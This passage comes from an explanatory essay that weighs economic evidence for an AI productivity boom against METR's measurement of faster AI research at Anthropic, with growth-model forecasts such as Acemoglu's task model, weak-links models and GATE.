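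The San Francisco Fed's figures also suggest a limited role for AI. Of the 2.5% annual growth since early 2023, 1.3 points came from capital investment and from working existing staff and equipment harder. That was nearly double their contribution from 2005 to 2022, which implies about 0.7 points a year in that period. Everything else contributed about 0.8 points a year in the earlier period and 1.2 in the later one. That leaves roughly 0.4 points of the one-point acceleration for AI, better management, remote work and any other cause. AI's total contribution could be larger, because capital investment includes the servers and software that firms buy to run AI.

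A better test is to compare industries. Soto and colleagues sorted them into three groups by exposure to AI:

- **High:** information, finance, and professional and business services
- **Medium:** manufacturing, retail and wholesale trade, education and health
- **Low:** construction, utilities, transport and warehousing, leisure and hospitality

Productivity has grown faster in the high-exposure group since before generative AI, and the three trends have stayed fairly steady. If the gap widened, AI might be the cause, but productivity in software and finance could also speed up for other reasons.

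In a Kansas City Fed analysis, *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, Cakir Melek and Miller (2026) found that productivity tended to grow faster in industries with higher AI adoption. But a small set of industries accounted for most of the national productivity gain since late 2022, and differences in AI adoption explained little of the change in how much each industry contributed to growth.

The information sector is the most likely place for an early effect. Its output per worker rose by 13.7% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, compared with 2.2% for the whole economy, according to FRED Blog's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026). The sector had already averaged 7.7% since 2010, so the latest rise was about six points above that average. The sector employs 1.8% of workers, but each produces about four times the national average, so it accounts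 for roughly 7% of output. Six extra points there would add about 0.4 points to national growth.

Some of that may come from selling AI. The sector includes data processing and data centres, and Carollo and colleagues note that AI developers now account for a noticeable part of the software industry's output. When an AI laboratory with a few thousand employees doubles its revenue, output per worker in the sector rises, even if the laboratory's customers work no faster. One year's growth in one sector is also weak evidence of a trend.

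### The case that the gain has already arrived

In February 2026 the economist Erik Brynjolfsson argued in the Financial Times that the productivity takeoff had become visible. As Imas recounts, Brynjolfsson pointed out that official revisions had lowered the count of US payroll jobs by about 403,000 while GDP growth stayed strong. He put productivity growth in 2025 at about 2.7%, nearly double the average of the previous decade, and suggested that firms were starting to benefit from their earlier investment in AI.

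Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who had been sceptical, changed his mind in March. He noted that productivity was 2.2% above the level the Congressional Budget Office had forecast in January 2020, and that its growth since late 2019 was the second fastest of any business cycle since 1973. He also cited the growing number of studies of individual businesses. Imas changed his assessment that month too.

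The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) lowered its estimates of hours worked for every quarter from the second of 2024 to the third of 2025 and left output unchanged, which raised measured productivity. The revision does not explain why fewer people produced the same output. The US has roughly 160 million payroll jobs, so a correction of 403,000 jobs changes the total by about 0.25%, which is about as large as the AI effect economists are trying to find.

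Later figures weakened the case. The Bureau cut its estimate of productivity growth in the last quarter of 2025 from an annual rate of 2.8% to 1.8%, according to Truflation's *Labor Productivity Shows Solid Increase Despite Q4 Revisions*. Growth for 2025 was 2.1% based on annual averages, or 2.5% from the end of 2024 to the end of 2025. In the third quarter of 2026, productivity was 2.4% higher than a year earlier. Productivity has kept growing at a good pace, but growth hasn't sped up as more firms have adopted AI.

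The 2.2% gap in Furman's comparison with the 2020 forecast is also smaller than it first appears, because it built up over six years, at less than 0.4 percentage points a year. It also reflects everything the forecasters failed to foresee, including the pandemic.

The studies of businesses are the more persuasive part of Furman's argument. Iñaki Aldasoro and colleagues, for example, used surveys of more than 12,000 European firms from 2019 to 2024 and estimated that adopting AI raised labour productivity by 4%. They tried to isolate AI's effect by matching the firms to similar American ones. If adopters employed a third of the workforce, a 4% gain at each would raise national productivity by about 1.3%, or a little under 0.3 percentage points a year over five years. Brynjolfsson and Furman could well be right that AI is contributing about this much, but calling it a "takeoff" is much harder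 to justify.

### Profits outside technology

In October 2026 Torsten Slok, an economist at the investment firm Apollo, described the financial payoff from AI to American companies outside technology as "zero", despite massive investment, in *No Signs of AI Payoff Outside the Tech Sector*.

Slok's claim is about company finances, not output per hour. Competition may turn savings from AI into lower prices rather than higher profits, as with Marlow Mutual and its rivals, and spending on AI reduces profits before the gains arrive. The lack of a payoff is therefore good evidence that most companies aren't yet making money from AI, but weaker evidence that AI hasn't made them more productive.

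Calling AI's effect "zero" is also too precise. If AI raised a company's profit from $12.0 million to $12.2 million, ordinary changes in wages, interest rates and sales would easily hide the increase.

Slok is right to separate technology companies from the rest. Profits per unit of output at nonfinancial corporations rose by 18.7% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. That total includes both sellers and buyers of chips and computing power, so it can't show whether the buyers have gained.

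### Fewer young people hired

Employment data show stronger hints of AI's effects, mostly on young workers. Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen studied monthly US payroll records up to September 2025. They found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 16% relative to older workers and less exposed jobs, even after accounting for firm-wide shocks. Employment of experienced workers held up much better.

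Seyed Hosseini Maasoum and Guy Lichtinger found much the same in the résumés of 62 million workers. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for people to integrate generative AI. Junior employment at adopters fell compared with other firms, mainly because adopters hired fewer junior workers, and senior employment hardly changed.

Imas also describes the main challenge to this interpretation. Morgan Frank and colleagues found that the risk of unemployment in occupations exposed to AI began rising in early 2022, before ChatGPT existed. They also found that graduates from 2021 onwards were already less likely to enter those jobs, so something else must have started the decline. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors reply that, once they compare workers within the same firm and month, the link with AI exposure becomes statistically significant only in 2024. They also argue that higher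 interest rates don't explain the decline, because exposed occupations tend to be less sensitive to them. Imas expects Brynjolfsson's team to be proved right about AI, but with the effect starting around 2024, which seems the most plausible way to reconcile the two sets of results.

The Yale Budget Lab's regular monitoring has found the labour market as a whole stable, and the Danish payroll data also showed no effect on pay or hours. These findings are compatible with real job losses among young workers. If 22- to 25-year-olds in highly exposed jobs made up 1% of all employment, a 16% fall in their employment would remove 0.16% of jobs, which would barely change the national unemployment rate. Soto and colleagues suggest tracking young people's unemployment separately for this reason.

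Hiring can fall before AI takes over the work. An employer who expects AI to do a junior analyst's job in two years may stop recruiting analysts now. Employment figures would then change before productivity figures, and would partly measure what employers believe about AI.

### How long a gain could stay hidden

US productivity growth varies from year to year because of recessions, shortages and errors in the data. Over the past few decades its standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, has been roughly 1.5 percentage points. Call this σ, and suppose AI adds δ points to growth every year. Averaging over n years reduces the noise to σ/√n. By the usual 95% standard, researchers have an even chance of detecting the effect when

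n = (1.96 × σ / δ)².

For an 80% chance, the 1.96 becomes 2.8. With σ at 1.5, the formula gives these waiting times:

| Extra growth from AI | Years for an even chance of detection | Years for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 points a year | 96 | 196 |
| 1 point a year | 9 | 18 |
| 3 points a year | 1 | 2 |

Halving the spread would cut these times to a quarter, but an effect of 0.3 points would still take 24 years to have an even chance of being detected. The calculation also understates the times, because it assumes that economists know exactly how fast productivity would have grown without AI. They don't know this, because the underlying rate has moved between 1.5% and 3.3% in the past 30 years.

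An effect of 0.3 points is realistic for the first few years. A rough St. Louis Fed calculation from 2025, based on workers' own reports of the time they saved, put the total gain since ChatGPT's launch at up to 1.1 to 1.3%, or around 0.4 points a year. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group that analyses economic policy, projected a contribution of only 0.01 points for 2025. For an effect that small, the formula gives a wait of about 86,000 years.

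Comparing industries can shorten the wait. Suppose AI adds 0.3 points to national growth, all of it from industries that produce a third of output. Growth in those industries then rises by 0.9 points. If the gap between their growth and that of other industries also varies by 1.5 points from year to year, researchers have an even chance of detecting the change after 11 years instead of 96. Comparing thousands of firms is quicker still, but it brings back the problem that adopters differ from other firms.

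The official figures can't distinguish a small gain from none, but an effect of three points would be hard to miss. The figures are therefore strong evidence that no economic takeoff was under way by late 2026.

### What the national accounts miss

The main thing official statistics leave out is the time and money firms spend on retraining, cleaning up data and redesigning their work. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that counting such investment related to computers and software would raise the level of US total factor productivity 15.9% above the official figures, a gap that built up over decades.

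Uncounted investment could easily hide a modest gain from AI, but not a boom, because it holds down measured growth only while it is rising as a share of the economy. If it goes from 1.0% of GDP to 1.3% in a year, measured growth is about 0.3 points too low that year. To hide three extra points of growth a year for three years, it would have to rise by about 9% of GDP, several times the size of the projected data-centre build-out.

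Services cause a different problem, because statisticians often estimate a service firm's output by dividing its revenue by a price index. Suppose Marlow Mutual's outside lawyers charge $300 an hour and used to take ten hours to prepare a defence, for a bill of $3,000. With AI they take six hours and charge $1,800. If the price index tracks the hourly rate, the lawyers' measured output falls by 40%, as do their hours, so their measured productivity stays the same. But they produce the same defence in six hours, so their actual output per hour has risen by 67%. Similarly, a hospital that finds more cancers in the same number of scans may record no additional output.

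Soto and colleagues add that the accounts may attribute gains from AI to capital instead of total factor productivity, or to the industry that buys an AI service instead of the one that supplies it. These faults are older than AI, so they can explain why a gain is missing from the figures only if they have become worse, or if AI improves the kinds of work that the accounts measure badly. The second is quite likely because so much AI use is in professional services.

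How much the weak figures should change someone's mind depends on what they expected. An economist who predicts an AI boom in the 2030s might have given a 95% chance of weak figures in 2026, and one who predicts no boom might have given 99%. Someone who thought the two equally likely to be right should now give the first a 49% chance instead of 50%. If the comparison were instead between the economist who predicts no boom and a forecaster who had been 80% sure of a visible boom by 2026, the forecaster's chance would fall from 50% to about 17%.

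The 1990s are a reason not to rely too heavily on initial productivity data. Mary Daly, the president of the San Francisco Fed, recalls in *The AI Moment?* (Daly, 2026) that data published in 1995 and 1996 showed no increase in productivity growth. Later revisions showed that growth had begun to accelerate before 1995. Alan Greenspan, then chair of the Federal Reserve, had distrusted the official numbers because they didn't fit the surge in computer investment or what executives were telling him.

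Daly was then starting her career at the San Francisco Fed, where she and her colleagues visited factories and found firms redesigning production around computers. In her example from 2026, by contrast, lenders use AI to review documents and check loan applications, which saves time and money, but the process of granting a loan has changed little. She compares this to installing an electric motor and leaving the factory floor unchanged.

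## Evidence of takeoff inside AI research

National statistics show no economic takeoff by late 2026, but a research takeoff could be under way without appearing in them. It should appear first at the companies that build AI, which can use a new model in their own research almost immediately. Outsiders used to rely mostly on what those companies chose to publish, but in November 2026 METR reported on eleven weeks inside Anthropic.

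### How the research loop speeds up or fades

In the research loop, each new model helps to build the next. A round takes less time than the last only if the new model speeds up research by more than the required work grows. Suppose the first round takes 12 months and produces a model that makes researchers 50% faster. If the next improvement needs 20% more work, the second round takes 9.6 months (12 × 1.2 ÷ 1.5). If it needs 80% more, the second round takes 14.4 months, so progress slows even though AI is helping more than before.

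Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers AI systems that could run this whole cycle alone, from choosing the research question to testing the new model. Sceptics often reply that hardware would still be a constraint, because a laboratory whose researchers think ten times faster has the same chips to test their ideas on.

The length of each round also matters. If every round took 80% as long as the one before, starting from 12 months, infinitely many rounds would fit into five years and capability would approach vertical growth. But the rounds would have to shrink to days and then seconds. If a laboratory can never build a new model in less than three months, the rounds stop shrinking after about four years, and progress is then very fast but steady. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that vertical growth is impossible unless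 the time per round rapidly approaches zero, and that it is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest. A laboratory can therefore speed up a great deal without heading for an explosion.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR had unusually close access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time staff inside the company between 12 August and 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic also gave METR forecasts for a future model (Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal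 systems or unreleased models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It stressed that this estimate is uncertain and that it would not be surprised by a speedup closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score.

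| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with before | Pace from AI's share alone |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) | 1.7 times |
| Range across alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times | 1.1 to 2.5 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times | 1.3 times |

The last column applies METR's guess that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. In the first row, 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would have multiplied the pace by 1.7. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same figure.

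METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but thinks that factors other than AI probably contributed to it in late 2025. It found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life".

The figure for all developers is lower, possibly because Anthropic's earlier results understated how good its models were, which would make 1.9 too high. Or Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are, in which case its own record could be the better guide. The benchmarks also have fewer hard questions left.

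Readers can't check the central conclusion. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and METR reports that the company removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said the information could speed up other AI developers, which is plausible because competitors would value knowing how to do research faster. METR also says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so it doesn't clearly prove the conclusion.

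There are still some reasons to trust METR's judgement. It took no payment from Anthropic, though it accepted free use of the models for its analysis. One team member had received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it, and METR had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. Mowshowitz also recalls that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so it had not set out to find this result.

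There is therefore now some hard evidence of a research takeoff, because an acceleration has been measured at one company over about a year. The view that AI caused most of that acceleration is an informed judgement that mostly can't be checked.

### A threshold met on expectations

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for when AI has dramatically accelerated progress. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that Anthropic meets this threshold when it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and can plausibly attribute the speedup to AI. In early November, the company told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had done so, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future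 models rather than what it had observed from current ones.

The statement is partly a forecast, so it adds little to METR's measurements. A company about to sell shares also has an interest in appearing to move fast. On the other hand, Anthropic had earlier been more cautious in public than in private. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version of Anthropic's August risk report described research as significantly faster "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators.

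METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Cotra reads METR's findings as showing that Anthropic has crossed the threshold on observed progress.

### How much faster researchers would have to work

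Doubling overall progress takes much more than doubling the speed of researchers. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, offers a rough calculation. Capability depends on both algorithms and training compute. If the growth of compute hasn't sped up, better algorithms have to arrive perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding them takes labour, L, and computing power for experiments, K. If the two matter equally, the pace of discovery is proportional to

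√(L × K).

If K stays the same, labour has to become four times as productive to double the pace and nine times as productive to triple it. Cotra raises the figure to about ten because a faster laboratory also uses up the easy improvements sooner.

In a July note, METR (2026) guessed that making researchers 3.5 times as fast would be enough to double overall progress. The gap between 3.5 and ten shows how little outsiders know about how the loop works.

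Anthropic's staff informally report a roughly twelvefold speed-up, which seems to support Cotra, though such reports have a poor record. In a May review, METR (2026) found that an earlier staff survey at Anthropic provided little evidence, partly because of its small sample and how it framed the questions. When staff later reported a fourfold gain, Redwood Research asked in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* what question they had been given and how long they had spent answering it.

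The amount of code written is also a poor measure. METR's July note suggests that AI may write twice as much code as a person for the same function. It adds that some of the extra code may be only 5 to 20% as valuable as the code people used to write, and that researchers may produce some of it because coding with AI is fun.

### Choosing better experiments

*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) more directly tests a part of AI research that AI would have to do well to drive its own improvement. It measures how well models choose experiments and interpret the results on eight open-ended AI research problems. A fixed coding agent ran the experiments, so a model couldn't do better just by writing better code. Sherburn recruited 24 experts and compared each model with the best expert attempt on each problem.

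Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95% interval: 1.15 to 4.37), so it could reach their score with less than half the computing power for experiments. A run cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's. Among the best models, this efficiency has doubled roughly every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

This looks like the sharp change one would expect from a research takeoff, but another result from the same study doesn't. The best models' final scores kept doubling about every 14.6 months, no faster than before, although models are reaching an expert's result with much less computing power. Sherburn also gave the models the problems to work on, so TasteVal doesn't test whether they can decide which problems are worth solving, as a laboratory's researchers must.

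### Task time horizons

METR's time horizons, which reached about an hour in early 2025, are the best-known measure of AI progress. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses over a hundred software tasks. Skilled people do the tasks first to establish how long each one takes. METR then runs each model about eight times per task and fits a curve to its successes and failures, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes. One way to write the curve is

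p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where p is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% horizon and b sets how steeply success falls on longer tasks. With h at 12 hours and b at 1, the model has an 80% chance only on tasks of up to three hours.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts the length of tasks that Claude models can complete at about four minutes for Claude 3 Opus in March 2024, about an hour and a half for Claude 3.7 Sonnet a year later, and twelve hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. It describes the trend as a doubling every four months, compared with every seven months previously. These three models don't show an acceleration by themselves, since task length doubled every 2.7 months between the first two and every four months between the last two. However, three models are far too few to establish a slowdown.

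The faster trend also began too early for AI-driven research to be the obvious cause. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* reports that time horizons are growing tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It links the faster growth to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from whether its attempts succeed, and predicts that growth will slow once such training takes up a sizable part of computing budgets.

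Time horizons are now a poor way to check METR's finding about Anthropic. If the horizon had kept doubling every four months from 12 hours in March 2026, it would have reached 48 hours by November. But METR (2026) acknowledges that even its updated set of tasks, introduced in January, has few that challenge the newest models. The latest observation in Poleg's chart *The Task Horizon*, which covers 26 models in METR's data, is from April 2026.

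### Naam's case against a runaway loop

The futurist Ramez Naam accepts that AI already helps improve itself and expects progress to remain extremely fast compared with other technologies. But in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) disputes the claim that fully automating AI research would lead to runaway progress. Each improvement is harder to find than the last, and maintaining the pace has taken exponentially more resources, so better AI may be necessary to prevent a slowdown. Large benchmark gains also shrink when researchers try to turn them into results.

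Using the best data available in September 2026, Naam estimates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. As a simplified illustration, suppose each gain in AI leads to a further gain a tenth to a fifth as large. A 10% improvement would then lead to a further 1 to 2%, and that to less than half a percent. All the rounds together would add up to between 11 and 12.5%. On this view, doubling the loop's strength would help AI companies considerably but would still fall far short of causing an explosion.

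Naam also argued that there were no signs of runaway acceleration. METR published its assessment less than six weeks later, using data on unreleased models that Naam could not have seen. Mowshowitz notes that the public models alone could look like a single jump followed by a return to the old pace, but adding the recent internal models raised the estimated acceleration from 1.7 to 1.9. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, although Anthropic redacted the details. The case that progress hasn't sped up is now weak, at least at Anthropic.

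The case against a runaway loop is stronger. A laboratory that doubles its pace and then holds it steady has accelerated once, while a self-sustaining loop would have to keep raising the pace. Cotra's reasoning even supports Naam here, because as easy improvements run out, AI has to speed up researchers more and more just to maintain the new pace. Cotra nonetheless thinks the gains could compound very rapidly. A second clear rise in the pace during 2027, without faster growth in computing power, would be strong evidence for that view.

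Noah Smith, the economics writer who published Naam's essay, replies that the dispute may matter less in practice than it seems. Smith is agnostic about an explosion but expects AI to soon become strongly superhuman in most or all respects, with or without one.

### From the laboratory to the claims department

Even if METR's estimate is exactly right and Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast, Marlow Mutual can't work out from this when its claims handlers will hand over disputed claims to AI.

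METR measured progress on well-specified tasks and says the connection with wider real-world ability is uncertain. Even within software, results depend heavily on the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* tentatively estimates that in March 2026 the 50% horizon for easily checked software tasks was between a month and several years, more than ten times the 12 hours on METR's broader set. Horizons were much shorter at high reliability. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) also warns that AI's abilities vary greatly between types of task. Some tasks, such as disputed insurance claims, are hard to check.

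Anthropic's researchers are also close to ideal users. They know how the models work, can judge the output, and need far less outside permission than an insurer does to change how they work. And they may have better models than Marlow can buy. If a laboratory keeps its strongest model for its own research, the pace of that research can double while customers see no change until the next release.

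Faster research could still bring adoption forward. In the earlier example, Marlow's model made uncaught errors in 4% of disputed claims, the rate halved every year, and AI became worth using after three years. If AI progress doubled in speed and this extended to judging claims, the error rate would halve every six months and the wait would shrink to 18 months. But if Marlow then needed two more years to connect its systems, satisfy its regulator and retrain its staff, doubling the pace of AI progress would shorten the total wait by 30%, from five years to three and a half.

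Better models could also shorten those two years by helping to connect Marlow's systems, even if they improved slowly at judging claims. They would do much less to speed up a regulator that wants to see a year of results.

Some customers seem to respond quickly to better models. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. But Ramp estimates that the top 1% of businesses provide most of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue, which suggests that such growth can come largely from technology companies and start-ups, with very little from insurers like Marlow.

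## Forecasts and the growth models behind them

A forecaster trying to date AI's economic effects has to judge how much of the economy's work AI will take over, how much that will save and how many years it will take. Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, lists 14 published forecasts of how much AI will add to annual growth, ranging from 0.07 to 30 percentage points. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) calculates that the gap between such extremes would be close to a quadrillion dollars by 2035.

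The table turns five of these forecasts into rough waiting times.

| Forecast | Extra growth per year | Time until AI has made output 10% larger |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, 2024 | 0.07 points | 136 years |
| OECD, 2024 (top of its main range) | 0.6 points | 16 years |
| Goldman Sachs, 2023 | 1.5 points | 6 years |
| Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, 2023 | 2.8 points | 3½ years |
| Epoch AI's GATE model, 2025 | 30 points | 4 months |

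These forecasts measure slightly different things, and the last column assumes that the extra growth starts at once. But Goldman Sachs's 1.5 points apply to the ten years after "widespread business adoption", and it noted that earlier productivity booms began about 20 years after the breakthrough, when roughly half of businesses had adopted the technology. The Atlanta Fed's survey of executives showed American firms past that mark by November 2025, while the Census Bureau's survey showed them only halfway there a year later. The start date that the Goldman Sachs forecast implies for a boom therefore depends on which survey is used.

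### The task model and Acemoglu's estimate

Many of the lower forecasts rely on Hulten's theorem, a result that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. Liang (2026), in *谁想体验一把集体失业？*, states it as a simple product:

productivity gain ≈ share of tasks affected × average cost saving.

The share is measured by cost, so even a very large improvement in a small part of the economy adds little to overall productivity. If translation accounted for 0.1% of the economy's costs and AI made all of it free, productivity would rise by about 0.1%.

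Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who shared the 2024 Nobel prize, used this formula to estimate AI's effect on US total factor productivity. He took 20% of tasks to be exposed to AI and assumed that firms could profitably automate 23% of those within ten years. That makes 4.6% of all tasks. On each of them AI saves 27% of the labour cost, but labour is only part of the total cost. Acemoglu's final result implies that it is about 53%. The whole calculation is then

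0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.53 ≈ 0.0066,

or 0.66% over ten years. Liang points out that US total factor productivity normally grows by 1 to 1.5% in a single year. (Cunningham's list gives 0.71%, from an earlier draft.) Acemoglu treats 0.66% as an upper limit, because the early experiments covered tasks that are easy to learn. After allowing for harder ones, he expects less than 0.53%.

The next table changes one input at a time, then several together.

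| Change to Acemoglu's inputs | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|
| None | 0.66% |
| AI saves 54% of labour costs instead of 27% | 1.3% |
| Firms automate half of the exposed tasks instead of 23% | 1.4% |
| AI can help with 60% of tasks instead of 20% | 2.0% |
| All three changes | 8.6% |
| Firms automate every task, but still save only 27% of labour costs | 14% |

Because the inputs are multiplied together, three moderate-looking changes raise the result 13-fold, to about 0.8 points a year. Two of Acemoglu's inputs also look out of date. The 20% comes from a study of what GPT-4 could do, and the 23% comes from a study of computer vision, not the kind of AI that drafts letters and writes code. Both should probably be higher for the models of 2026. The 27% is harder to improve on, since trial results range from large savings to a slowdown, and weak pass-through means firms keep only part of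 what they save on a task.

Other researchers have put their own inputs into the same framework. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel found a median of 0.68 points a year. *AI Economics* (2026) compares Acemoglu's result with an estimate of 0.7 to 1.8 points a year from Anthropic's usage data, and attributes the gap to different views of what AI does when people use it. Anthropic's data cover tasks for which people chose to use Claude, so the savings they show are probably larger than those on a typical exposed task. Even so, an estimate of 0.5 to 1 point a year is now easier to defend than Acemoglu's figure.

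Acemoglu's ten years is an assumption about how fast firms adopt AI, not a result of the formula. An IMF study of Europe used almost the same inputs but assumed five years, which by itself doubles the annual gain. The formula also leaves out new products and faster research. Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek started from a similar calculation, in which cognitive work makes up 60% of the economy and becomes 30% more productive, for a gain of 18% over ten years. They then added a percentage point of growth every year because some cognitive workers are researchers.

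### Weak links

Hulten's theorem works well for small changes, but it can't describe an economy in which machines do most of the work. Economists often describe such an economy with a "weak links" model, in which production needs many different tasks and the slowest ones hold back the rest.

In the simplest version, every product needs all tasks in fixed proportions. If AI does a share f of them for free, and the people who used to do them move to the remaining tasks, output rises by a factor of

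1 / (1 − f).

Automating the first 10% of tasks raises output by 11%. Automating half of all tasks doubles output, and so does going from 80% to 90%. Early gains are therefore weak evidence for or against large later gains.

Charles Jones, a Stanford economist, uses the weak-links idea in "AI and Our Economic Future", an article in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*. Conversable Economist summarises the article's medium-term conclusion in the title *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026). Over several decades, Jones thinks growth could exceed 5% a year if AI automates nearly all the weak links, compared with about 2% a year per person over the past 150 years. Jones took leave to work at Anthropic in June 2026, but Anthropic first approached him when the article was in proof, so the job can't explain what he wrote.

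Jones and Tonetti (2026) fitted a model of this kind to US history. They found that machines have improved at individual tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people, so automation helps mainly by moving work to machines that keep improving. According to *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), their projections include output only 4% higher by 2040, or about 0.3 percentage points a year, and a growth explosion that might become detectable after 2100. Under other assumptions, the same model produces growth of more than 20% a year.

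Epoch AI's GATE model gives far earlier dates. In Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, growth can exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks, although growth above 30% requires automating 50 to 70%. This is the optimists' best reply to the weak-links argument, because it means growth can accelerate before AI automates every task. But in the simple version above, automating 30% of tasks raises output by only 43% in total. For output to grow by another 20% the following year, the share of tasks automated would have to rise from 30% to about 42%. GATE is more flexible, but it also relies on a very fast build-up, with spending on computing power that may exceed 10% of world output. Ege Erdil, GATE's lead author, has said that he doesn't personally expect 30% growth in the US over the next ten years.

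### How growth could become explosive

*Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, 2026) lists several people who expect growth far above 5%. Amodei has suggested 10 to 15% a year, and Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay "Situational Awareness" mentions 30% or more. The Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas advises people to prepare for "economic doublings" in the 2030s.

Moll and Imas recommend asking how much richer people will be in 15 years before working out the growth rate. Becoming twice as rich in that time requires growth of 4.7% a year, and becoming ten times as rich requires 16.6%. Another 15 years at the higher rate would make people a hundred times as rich as today. If growth stays at 2% for the first five years, the rate required over the remaining ten rises to about 6% a year for the doubling and 25% for the tenfold rise. In the simple weak-links model, that tenfold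 rise would mean automating 90% of all work by 2041.

Standard growth theory doesn't rule this out. Normally, extra machines add less and less because there are only so many people to work with them. If machines can do everything that people do, this limit disappears and output is simply A × K, where K is the stock of capital and A is what a dollar of capital produces in a year. The growth rate is then

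g = s × A − δ,

where s is the share of output that the economy invests and δ is the share of capital that wears out each year. Suppose s is 25% and δ is 5%. If a dollar of capital produces 33 cents a year, the economy grows by about 3.3%. If it produces a full dollar, growth is 20%. Replacing workers is therefore not enough for double-digit growth. The machines must also be productive enough to make something worth their own cost every year or so.

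Growth can keep accelerating if machines also do the research. Jones, quoted in AEI's *Transformative growth with AI is likely explosive growth is science fiction*, explains that this creates increasing returns because any number of factories can use the same idea at once. Suppose doubling the stock of machines raises output 2.2-fold. If the first doubling takes ten years, the second takes 9.1 and the third 8.3, and infinitely many doublings would fit into 110 years. If each doubling tripled output instead, they would fit into 30 years. Both economies are "explosive" in the mathematical sense, but only the second would matter to anyone planning for the 2040s. AEI warns that the further economists take a model from the conditions it was built for, the more likely one of its simplifications is to matter.

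### Five assumptions behind double-digit growth

Moll and Imas think the explosion in AI capabilities that technologists predicted is already happening. But they consider economic growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, because five assumptions would all have to hold. They call 4 to 5% a much more reasonable baseline.

**Automation has to be fast and reach the whole economy.** Current evidence supports this assumption least. Most American firms that use AI use it in three or fewer business functions, and rarely in production. Optimists can point to the GATE model, in which partial automation is enough, or to start-ups that could take customers from firms that are slow to adopt AI. Even then, automation would have to spread each year through a large part of the economy, including construction, transport and care, where robots would have to do much of the work.

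**People have to keep spending heavily on what AI automates.** Suppose consumers spend $50 out of every $100 on goods that AI can produce without people. AI cuts the price of these goods by 90%, and people buy four times as many. Their spending on these goods falls to $20, and they spend the other $30 on things like housing and restaurant meals. A further 20% rise in automated output now adds 4 points to growth instead of 10. Growth could stay higher if robots also cook and build houses, or if people spend the money they save on new automated products, but economists have studied these possibilities very little. Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026) criticizes economic studies of AI because nearly all examine how it raises productivity, and few examine what people will want the extra productivity for.

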